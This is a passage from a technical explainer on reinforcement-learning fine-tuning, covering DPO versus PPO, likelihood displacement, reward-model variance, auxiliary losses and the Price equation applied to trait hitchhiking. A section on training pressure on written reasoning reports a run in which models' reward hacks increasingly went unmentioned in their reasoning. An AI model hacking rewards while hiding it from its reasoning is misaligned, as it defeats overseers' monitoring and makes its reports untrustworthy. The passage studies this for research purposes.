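With finite data, the loss may no longer have this optimum. If a dataset contains a single comparison between two responses, the best-fitting preference probability is 100%, not 73%. For any positive β, the DPO loss keeps falling as the probability of the preferred response grows relative to that of the other. The loss of a separate reward model also keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows.

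The comparison also does not constrain the probability of any third response. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy generates each of two responses half the time and never generates a third. If a = π(y_w) and b = π(y_l), the DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest when b = 0. A policy that generates the preferred response 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss. Optimising a reward model with the KL penalty cannot produce this policy, because π* never generates a response that the reference never generates.

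That proof depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never assign. If the reference gave the third response even a tiny probability, a reward model that fitted the data perfectly could still score that response highly enough for π* to favour it. In practice, PPO differs from DPO because it samples responses outside the dataset, scores them with the reward model and applies the KL penalty to them.

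Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using eight prompts, eight possible responses and small neural networks. Some responses were missing from the data, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the missing responses, but PPO with a KL penalty still gave them low probabilities.

The gaps were much larger with language models. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on general instructions gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. Training on a dataset of safety comparisons raised this to 55.4% with DPO and 99.5% with PPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses first, which brought it closer to the data, raised DPO's result to 71.8%. Repeatedly sampling new responses, labelling them with a reward model and running DPO again raised it to 99.7% in the second round, although the answers were less helpful than PPO's.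 This suggests that much of DPO's disadvantage in safety came from the fixed dataset.

On competitive programming problems, a Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test set before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. PPO had the advantage of testing new programs during training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function.

A more recent comparison shows a less consistent gap. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a separate "gold" reward model. Summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model outscored the reference summaries 62.2% of the time after training with a form of GRPO and 45.9% of the time after DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.5%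 and 68.0%.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO can make the preferred response less likely, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it falls even when both probabilities drop, as long as the dispreferred response's probability drops by a larger factor.

This happens partly because responses share parameters. In a table with one score per response, a DPO step on a single pair raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, which always makes the preferred response more likely. A language model instead computes each token's score by multiplying a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, by a list of numbers for that token, so changing the hidden state changes every token's score.

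Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, and the tokens "Yes", "No" and "Never" have the values 2, −1 and −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes h up, because −1 is greater than −2. If h rises by 1, the score of "No" rises by 1 relative to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 3 relative to "No". Probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5% for "Yes", "No" and "Never" would then become 70%, 30% and 1%.

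Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found the same effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

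*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists proposed causes of displacement, including pairs of similar responses, multiple training examples, limited model capacity and initial fine-tuning. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement does not require multiple training examples, and Razin and colleagues also saw it in models without initial fine-tuning. Their theory points to similarity between the model's hidden states for the two responses. They turned this similarity into a score and ran DPO on groups of 512 examples from a standard preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop.

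The most worrying result was that safety training with DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. The researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from a model that already refused most of them, and labelled refusals as preferred. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The training loss fell as usual, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

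Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also raised them, but by less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes training with such a term. The reward implied by the model's probabilities stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 for preferred responses and fell to −14.2 for rejected ones. The paper did not test whether displacement would have occurred without the term.

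Changing the objective can also reduce displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) compares DPO with SquaredPO, a variant based on a different divergence. Of the preferred responses that had become less likely after one pass through a summarisation dataset, 99.99% became even less likely in the second pass with DPO, compared with 10.91% with SquaredPO. But less displacement doesn't guarantee a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat DPO itself after a correction for multiple comparisons.

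### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Engineers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Two perfectly accurate reward models agree on the best response to every prompt, so they have the same optimum without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty can make their optima differ, because the optimal policy π* then depends on the size of the reward gaps between responses as well as on how the responses are ranked.

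Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy says little about training speed. What matters more is the *reward variance*, which measures how much the reward differs among responses that the current model is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

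At almost any level of accuracy, training is therefore fast with some reward models and arbitrarily slow with others. The reward's variance also depends on the language model. If a good response earns 1 and all others earn 0, the variance is 0.25 for a model that writes the good response half the time, but about 0.001 for one that writes it once in 1,000 attempts.

To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, using an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. They also made a squeezed version of the true reward, which ranked all responses in the same order but gave them closer scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so the differences in variance did not come from their units.

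| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the initial model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| Reward model trained on the initial model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for its accuracy on the initial model's responses. The ordering can reverse in longer runs, because the true reward levels off sooner with an inaccurate reward model and may then fall, so which reward model is better depends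 partly on when training stops.

### Reference resets against a weaker penalty

Another test changes the KL penalty during training. With a *reference reset*, the engineer periodically replaces the reference policy with the current model. If every stage converges, the optimum after k stages is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference. A single run with a penalty of β/k has the same optimum. An engineer could also keep the original reference and reduce the penalty to β/k in stage k, which would give the same optimum at every stage.

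Ackermann and colleagues compared these options on the summarisation task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, usually resetting the reference every 200 steps. The decaying penalty did better than a fixed one but worse than the resets. They also compared a run using resets with β = 0.3 to one using a fixed β of 0.06. After 1,200 steps, or six stages, the resets correspond to a single penalty of 0.05. The two runs scored similarly on the reward model used for training, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score.

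| Model | Preferred to reference summaries, fixed penalty | Preferred to reference summaries, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers' explanation is that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on the reward. Late in each stage, they saw the gradient shrink and the reward model become more accurate on the current model's responses. They also proved a link between flatness and accuracy, but only for continuous actions and a smooth true reward, whereas text consists of discrete tokens.

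Incomplete convergence could also contribute. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces a good response 0.1% of the time, and the penalty is β = 0.2. If the first stage converges, it raises that rate to 13%, and the target for the second stage is 96% with either method. If the first stage stops at 1%, a reset makes that policy the new reference and lowers the second target to 60%, while the decaying penalty leaves it at 96%. Resets therefore keep a slow learner closer to the policy it has already reached.

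How the researchers implemented the penalty may also matter. They used the standard KL estimate from a popular software library and differentiated it as part of the loss. If that estimate was k3, as is common in GRPO code, training enforced the reversed penalty that Tang and Munos identified, and the equivalence no longer holds. In the same example, two fully converged stages with a reset would then give the good response a probability of 97%, compared with 90% for the decaying penalty.

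## Auxiliary losses on a shared network

Engineers often train an agent's network on an extra prediction task. For example, an agent learning to play a game might also learn to predict the next image on the screen. The reward stays the same and the agent does not use the prediction to choose actions, so the extra task seems unable to change what the agent learns to do.

Training with an auxiliary loss usually minimises

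L_main(θ, φ_main) + λ L_aux(θ, φ_aux),

where L_main trains the policy and its value estimates, L_aux is the auxiliary loss and λ is its weight. Both tasks use the parameters θ, which typically make up most of the network. Each φ belongs to one task's output layers, or *head*.

If the tasks share no parameters, minimising the sum of the main and auxiliary losses is the same as training two separate networks. If they share parameters but the network has enough capacity to minimise both losses at once, every minimum of the sum is also a minimum of the main loss. The policy is therefore still optimal after full convergence, although the auxiliary loss may affect which of several optimal policies the agent learns.

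### Two parameters with conflicting gradients

A toy problem from Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, shows what happens when the network cannot minimise both losses at once. The tasks share two parameters and have none of their own:

L_main = θ₁² + θ₂²

L_aux = (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)².

The main loss is lowest at (0, 0) and the auxiliary loss at (1, 1). With an auxiliary weight of λ = 1, their sum is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where the main loss is 0.5 instead of 0. At that point the main gradient is (1, 1) and the auxiliary gradient is (−1, −1), so they cancel and training stops. In general, both parameters end up at λ/(1 + λ), so any positive weight moves the minimum away from the main task's minimum.

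The auxiliary loss can still help at first. The table shows the main loss for two runs that start at (2, 2) and use a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps | Trained on the main loss only | Trained on both losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 25 | 2.91 | 2.17 |
| 55 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

Until both parameters fall below 1, the two gradients point in the same direction, and the auxiliary loss acts like a higher learning rate. After that, the gradients conflict. An engineer would conclude that the auxiliary loss helps if they stopped training at step 25, but that it hurts if they stopped at step 100.

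### Auxiliary tasks in deep reinforcement learning

An influential early system was UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It started from A3C, a policy gradient method with a critic, and added three tasks:

- *Pixel control* divides the screen into a grid and learns, for each cell, a Q-function for changing its pixels as much as possible.
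- *Reward prediction* uses three recent frames to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- *Value replay* gives the critic extra training on stored experience.

Only the main policy chose actions. Because rewards were rare, Jaderberg and colleagues chose the examples for reward prediction so that half contained a reward. They reasoned that skewing the data would not bias the policy, because the agent used the predictor only to shape its features, the internal quantities that the network computes from the image. The skewed data don't change the targets for the policy and critic, but they can still affect the policy through the shared features. The researchers also noted that an agent with shared parameters has to balance the main task against the auxiliary ones.

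On Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C, and it learned about ten times faster. It also beat a version of A3C that learned to reconstruct its input images. All these agents had the same rewards and therefore the same optimal policies, so the gap in their scores came from what they learned within the training budget.

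This influence may be harmful. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that too much weight on pixel control could bias the features toward whatever changes the pixels most, and lead the agent to seek out unpredictable scenes. That would resemble the television problem with exploration bonuses, even though pixel control adds nothing to the main reward. The paper raises this as a possibility, not an experimental finding.

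Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020) write in *Work in Progress* that an auxiliary task can help the network either find the same features sooner or find different and possibly better ones. Their experiments used A2C, a close relative of A3C, in a first-person video game, with the auxiliary task of predicting a discounted sum of future images. Without this task, the agent learned well from stretches of 128 steps but failed with stretches of 8. Adding the task restored the original performance and sometimes exceeded it.

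With stretches of 32 steps and no auxiliary task, six of ten runs that differed only in random seed stopped improving early and did not recover, while the others kept learning. This split was not visible in the averages. An auxiliary loss may therefore matter mainly by changing the odds that a run gets stuck. Too little or too much weight on the loss lowered performance, and the best weight ranged from 10 to 500 across tasks.

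The choice of auxiliary task can matter as much as its weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) describes an evolutionary search over losses for predicting one part of a short stretch of experience from another. One test task was to make a simulated cheetah run, with a maximum score of 1,000. After 500,000 steps, agents averaged 613 with the loss that the search selected and 518 with CURL, a hand-designed loss. Image-based SAC, the reinforcement learning method to which both losses were added, averaged 99 on its own, so even CURL raised the score about fivefold. The 613 is probably inflated, because the search had used this same task to choose its winner.

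### Which features an auxiliary task favours

In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) worked out which features a set of prediction tasks produces. They model the network as a function that computes d features of each state and a head that predicts each target as a weighted sum of those features. If d is smaller than the number of states, the features that minimise the average squared error span the top d *principal components* of the targets, which are the d independent patterns across states that account for the largest share of the targets' total squared size.

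For example, suppose an agent can be in the left or right room of a house, with a lamp on or off, which makes four states. The correct value for the main task is 1 in the left room and −1 in the right. The auxiliary target is 2 when the lamp is on and −2 when it is off. Suppose also that the network has only one feature. If the feature tracks the lamp, the main-task head's best prediction is 0 everywhere, which gives a squared error of 4 summed across the four states. If it tracks the room, the auxiliary head's best prediction is 0 everywhere, which gives an error of 16 and adds 16λ to the total loss.

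The best feature therefore tracks the room if λ is below 1/4 and the lamp if λ is above 1/4. If it tracks the lamp, the agent's value estimates are the same in both rooms, giving it no reason to prefer the left one. The network can represent the main value function exactly, so its restricted optimum for the main task alone is the true optimum, and the error comes only from the joint loss. With two features, the network would learn both targets exactly.

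Bellemare and colleagues tested different prediction targets in a grid world with four rooms and 104 states, using networks with 16 features. Some networks learned to predict only the value function of a policy that moves at random. Their features captured the rough distance to the goal and little else. Others learned to predict the value functions of 1,000 policies, each of which takes a fixed, randomly chosen action in every state. Those features were even worse, because almost all such policies avoid the goal.

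The most useful targets were 1,000 *adversarial value functions*. Each is the value function of a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the states' values, with random positive or negative weights. Such a policy seeks reward from some states and avoids it from others. The resulting features picked out individual rooms and the paths between distant states.

The researchers then used the features to learn a policy for reaching the goal. Features from the single value function did not support a good policy, even when the network had more of them. Features from the adversarial value functions worked about as well as an established method based on the layout of the grid. This was more a demonstration than a practical method, because the researchers needed a table of all the states to compute the adversarial value functions.

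A network can therefore represent one value function perfectly and still have poor features for learning. An improving agent passes through many policies, and its features must be able to represent the value of each one.

### How features change during training

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied the path that features take. They began with value estimates in a table for a fixed policy. In *temporal difference* learning, each estimate moves toward the next reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If E is the list of errors in the estimates and P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states, then

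dE/dt = −(I − γP)E,

where I is the identity matrix. A pattern of errors that P multiplies by μ (an *eigenvector* with *eigenvalue* μ) shrinks at rate 1 − γμ. Patterns with μ close to 1, which typically vary smoothly between neighbouring states, therefore last longest.

Suppose there are two states, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.75 at each step, and γ = 0.9. The error is initially 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The pattern in which both errors are equal has μ = 1 and shrinks at rate 0.1, while the pattern in which they are opposite has μ = 0.5 and shrinks at rate 0.55. After 5 units of time, the errors are about 0.34 and 0.27. The error has spread to the second state because the agent moves between the two.

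*Monte Carlo* learning moves each estimate directly toward the full return. It converges to the same values, but its intermediate estimates differ. Every error shrinks at rate 1, so after the same time the errors are 0.007 and 0. The estimates gain no information about how the states connect beyond what the correct values contain.

Lyle and Rowland analysed networks in which many heads all predict the main return from shared features. They proved that, with infinitely many heads, fixed head weights and no reward, the features follow the same equation as the errors above. The features come to reflect how the states connect, but also shrink toward zero. An agent that goes a long time without a reward could therefore lose the features it needs to learn from its first reward.

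An auxiliary task in which each head predicts the return for its own randomly generated reward function avoids this collapse, because the features converge to something other than zero. Lyle and Rowland therefore expected this task to help most in games where rewards are rare. They added it to a version of DQN and compared it with other auxiliary tasks on five Atari games. They also tested a harder version of Pong that hid negative rewards from the agent. The task worked well where rewards were rare, notably in Montezuma's Revenge. It also helped in games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected, although learning was unstable in Seaquest. The prediction was partly right, but the theory does not explain all of the benefit.

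The proofs keep the head weights fixed, whereas a real network trains them together with its features. In an experiment that trained both, using a four-room grid world with 10 features and 20 heads, the plotted feature quickly came to resemble a smooth pattern across the rooms, as the theory predicts, but later converged to a jagged one. The features that an auxiliary task produces can therefore depend on when training stops.

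### Using the auxiliary loss only when gradients agree

Du and colleagues tried to restore a guarantee by switching the auxiliary loss on and off during training. At each step, their method computes the *cosine similarity* between the two losses' gradients with respect to the shared parameters. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. If it is negative, the method ignores the auxiliary gradient for that step.

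Let G be the main gradient and V the auxiliary one. A small step of size α along −(G + V) reduces the main loss by about

α(|G|² + G·V).

When the similarity is not negative, G·V is at least zero, so the reduction is at least as large as with the main gradient alone. Du and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, this kind of update converges to a local minimum of the main loss. In the two-parameter example, the method uses both losses for 27 steps and then drops the auxiliary one. After 55 steps the main loss is 0.64, compared with 0.87 in both earlier runs, and it keeps falling toward zero.

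The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, and Du and colleagues constructed an example in which their method is slower than training on the main loss alone. A step that lowers the main loss more now can lead to a region where later progress is slow. Large networks also have many local minima, and the auxiliary gradient can affect which one a run reaches. The guarantee is weaker than policy invariance because two runs that satisfy it can end with different policies.

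It also assumes exact gradients. In one experiment, Du and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of small grid worlds. In each pair, a teacher had learned the version with rewards of 5 and 10, and the agent had to learn the version without the rewards of 10. The auxiliary loss trained the agent to copy the teacher, which was useful at first and then misleading. After 10,000 steps, the average return was about 1 with the main loss alone, 0 with copying alone, 1 with the sum of the two losses, and 3 with the new method. But when the teacher was perfect for the agent's own task, adding the losses worked better than the new method. The agent estimated the policy gradient from a single sample, and the noise in that estimate often made the method reject good advice.

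An image-recognition test shows another limit. The main task was to recognise handwritten digits, and the auxiliary task was to recognise the same digits rotated by 135 degrees. The average error on new images over ten runs was 2.11% with the main task alone, 2.50% with both tasks and 2.37% with the new method. The method removed only a third of the error that the auxiliary task added. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the training loss and not the error on new images.

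More recent work has not closed these gaps. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, lists auxiliary training among the ways to use a larger training budget. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that auxiliary tasks have no theoretical guarantee of helping with the main objective, and that engineers still have to tune the tasks' weights.

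### Blocking the gradient in a robot policy

*Wiring Matters* (2026) reports a severe conflict in a *vision-language-action* model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The researchers added a head that predicts affordances, the actions that objects make possible, such as grasping. When they let this head's loss train the shared network in preliminary experiments, the model's ability to follow instructions collapsed.

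They used a *stop-gradient*, which lets the head use the shared features but prevents its loss from changing them. This makes the auxiliary loss as harmless as it would be with separate parameters, but it also removes the usual way for an auxiliary task to help. They therefore added a layer that feeds the head's features back into the policy.

Engineers usually start such a layer at zero so that it does not disturb a pretrained model. *Wiring Matters* found that the layer's weights may then stay near zero. If the policy can already do its training task with the existing features, the main loss does little to change the layer. The added features then do not affect the robot's actions, leaving only a smaller, indirect benefit from training. Random starting values avoid this problem but disturb the pretrained model from the first step. Blocking the harmful gradient made the auxiliary task safe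 to add, but its usefulness still depended on the layer's starting values.

### Training pressure on a model's written reasoning

Training can also put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run in which the reasoning was visible to the training signal. The run was not part of any production model. Google looked for *reward hacks*, ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

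During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that were silent, meaning the model did not mention them, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. By that estimate, silent hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates any improvement in behaviour.

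No invariance theorem covered this run, because a reward that depends on the reasoning is a different objective from one that depends on the solution alone. Suppose any solution that passes the tests, including a hack, gets a reward of 1, and a penalty subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a hack. An open hack then gets 0.5, while a silent one still gets 1. An honest attempt that succeeds 70% of the time gets 0.7 on average, which is more than an open hack but less than a silent one.

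Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. However, Google compared two existing runs rather than planning an experiment with many repetitions. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the changed reward from that of the shared network, which writes both the reasoning and the solution.

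The run does show that a signal aimed at one output can change how that output relates to another. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have found about 89% of its hacks described there at the start of the run, and about 64% by the end.

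## Training with hints: how behaviour that the reward ignores can change

In Google's run, the reward depended on the model's written reasoning, but training can also change behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. The same happens in animal breeding. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, the foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to describe similar side effects in language models. Its main experiment added hints to arithmetic questions.

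### The Price equation for one training step

A *trait* is any property of a response that someone can score. For example, the score s might be 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 otherwise. The *trait level* T is the average score over all prompts and responses, weighted by how often each occurs.

A training step changes these frequencies. Let ω be a response's probability after the step divided by its probability before, so ω = 1.2 means that the response became 20% more common. The average of ω under the old probabilities is 1, because the new probabilities also sum to 1. If the step changes a response's score from s to s + Δs, the new trait level is the old-probability average of ω(s + Δs). The change is therefore

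ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs],

where E means an average under the old probabilities. Since E[ω] = 1, the first two terms equal E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s. This gives the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The covariance is the *selection* term. It is positive when the responses that become more common tend to have the trait. The other term, *transmission*, measures changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, since a flattering response is equally flattering whichever model wrote it.

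Suppose a model has four possible responses to a question, and a training step makes correct responses 20% more common and wrong ones 20% less common.

| Response | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct and plain | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong and flattering | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

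The step doesn't depend on flattery, but it raises the rate of flattery from 50% to 56%. The covariance is (0.48 + 0.08) − 1 × 0.50 = 0.06, which matches the rise of 6 percentage points. If all four responses had started with a probability of 25%, the same step would have left flattery at 50%.

Now suppose an instrument scores the trait from the model's internal activity, and the first response's score rises from 1 to 1.1 after the step. The transmission term is then 0.4 × 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.048, and the measured trait level rises by 0.108 in total.

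### A trait correlated with quality

Soubki and colleagues first trained a table-based policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions per prompt. Each action had a random quality, which determined its chance of earning a reward, and some also had a trait. The researchers made the trait more or less common among high-quality actions, but the reward never depended on it. They then ran 2,000 updates of GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

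The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The sum of the covariances matched the measured trait level at every step, but the equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, so the match is not evidence about how training works. With at least 64 sampled responses per step, the estimated trait level at the end of training was within 0.0052 of the exact one.

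More training would not remove this side effect. If half of all actions have the trait and its underlying correlation with quality is 0.5, about 83% of the best actions have it, so the optimal policy has it too. The hint experiment differs because its optimal policy lacks the trait entirely.

### Arithmetic questions with unreliable hints

The hint experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice arithmetic question, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four possible answers, and a hint such as "My guess is B." The model received a reward of 1 for the correct letter and 0 otherwise, whether or not its answer matched the hint.

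The researchers trained models under six conditions, five with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time and one with no hints. They trained three models per condition for 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions and eight responses per question. Within each seed, all six conditions used the same questions in the same order.

To measure how much the hints influenced a model, they asked it 512 new questions, each once with one wrong hint and once with another. The score is how often the model gave the first hint's answer when shown that hint, minus how often it gave that same answer when shown the second hint. A model that always copies the hint scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

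Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint still had almost no effect at the end of training. The Price estimates, averaged over seeds, came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

Changing the hint rate preserves the optimum, because a policy that always answers correctly is optimal in all six conditions. But it changes the ranking of policies. Copying the hint does better than guessing when hints are right half the time and worse when they are right 10% of the time. An engineer who knew only that the optimum was preserved would have predicted the same behaviour from every run.

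### Restricted optimum or early stopping?

The network may copy the hints because it cannot do the arithmetic, which would make following good hints the best policy it can represent. Alternatively, it may be able to learn the arithmetic, but training stopped too soon.

The setup makes the first explanation plausible. Responses could contain at most 16 tokens, so the model had to do most of the calculation without writing it out. A model that can't do any arithmetic has a simple best policy in each condition.

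| Hints right in training | Reward for always copying | Best reward without arithmetic | Hint effect under that best policy | Measured hint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30%, by avoiding the hint | −0.33 | Near 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 25%, by any policy | Undetermined | Near 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50%, by copying | 1 | Near 1 |
| 75% | 75% | 75%, by copying | 1 | Near 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 90%, by copying | 1 | Near 1 |

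The 10% condition does not fit. A hint that is right only 10% of the time is still informative, because each of the other three options is then right 30% of the time. A model that answers without doing the arithmetic should learn to avoid the suggested letter, but the measured effect stayed near zero.

Partial arithmetic ability does not resolve this. Suppose the network's own answer is right with probability a, and its errors are independent of the hint and spread evenly over the wrong options. When the answer and the hint disagree, following the hint is better only if hints are right with probability greater than a. Copying hints that are right 50% of the time is thus the best available policy only if a is below 50%. If a is below 50%, however, the best policy in the 10% condition never picks the suggested letter, and its hint effect lies between −0.22 and −0.33. Under these assumptions,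 the 10% and 50% runs cannot both have reached their restricted optimum, unless the network can copy the suggested letter but cannot avoid it.

Early stopping easily explains the 10% result. Avoiding bad hints raises the reward by at most five percentage points over ignoring them, while copying 50% hints raises it by 25 points over guessing. The larger gain gives a much stronger training signal, so 100 updates could be enough to learn copying but not avoidance.

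It is less clear whether the copying models could have done better. The task is easier than it looks, because the wrong options differ from the correct one by at most 20 and usually end in a different digit. In the example above, 6 + 2 = 8 and 8 × 6 = 48, so the answer must end in 8, and of the options 356, 344, 359 and 348, only the last does. A policy that computed only the last digit would be right about 86% of the time without a hint. If it also used the hint, it would beat copying in every condition. If the network can represent that policy, copying is not its restricted optimum.

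Training for longer may not answer the question, because a model that copies learns almost nothing from GRPO. Its eight responses to a question all give the same letter and earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero. This experiment also had no KL penalty to pull the model back toward its starting point.

Suppose a model trained with 75% hints copies the hint 99% of the time and otherwise picks another letter at random. In an average update, 12 of the 16 hints are right, and about one response departs from a right hint and loses its reward. Only about one response in every ten updates departs from a wrong hint and happens to be correct, so on balance training pushes the model to copy even more. The model can leave this state only if its rare departures already depend on the arithmetic. A run in this state could look converged for a very long time.

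A better experiment would have two stages:

1. Train the same network, with the same token limit, directly on the correct letters while the hints are present. If it becomes more accurate than the hints, copying is not the best policy it can represent. Failure would be weaker evidence, since this training might also stop short.
2. Start reward training from the resulting model at the same hint rate. If it keeps its accuracy while the original run still copies, the two runs differ because of where they started and how long they trained, and not because of the network's capacity.

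If copying is a restricted optimum, the engineer needs a larger network, more room for working or different hints. If training stopped short, a longer run or a better starting point could be enough.

### Tracking features inside a model

Another experiment by Soubki and colleagues tracked traits in a model's internal activity instead of its text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. From 32,768 features in the middle of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, they chose 15: five whose activity correlated positively with correct answers before training, five with a negative correlation and five with almost none. They then trained the model for 20 updates to solve arithmetic word problems.

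Across individual updates, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and were about the same size on average. As with the table-based policy, this agreement mainly confirms that a modest sample is enough to estimate the covariance well.

Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. These changes levelled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve. A feature's initial correlation with reward was therefore a good predictor of the direction of its first change, but not of the change's size.

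Soubki and colleagues also made the problem easier by training only the layers above the one they measured. A given text then always produced the same feature activity, so the transmission term was zero. In ordinary training, every layer can change, and the direction that represents a concept can rotate. Measurements along the original direction might then show a decline in a trait when only the direction representing it had changed. They acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in real training runs.

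### From accounting to forecasting

Calculating ω requires the updated model, so an engineer can use the Price equation to attribute a change that has already happened, but not to forecast the next one. A forecast also requires a rule for how training changes probabilities, and different rules can give different forecasts even in the four-response example.

If every step multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, the two correct responses keep their initial ratio of four to one, and flattery approaches 80% as the wrong responses disappear. The softmax policy gradient instead raises each correct response's score in proportion to its probability, so their ratio grows. With exact gradients, flattery reaches about 98% by the time accuracy reaches 99%, and continues toward 100%. Both correct responses earn the same reward, so any mixture of them is optimal. The learning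 rule and the starting point determine which mixture the model learns.

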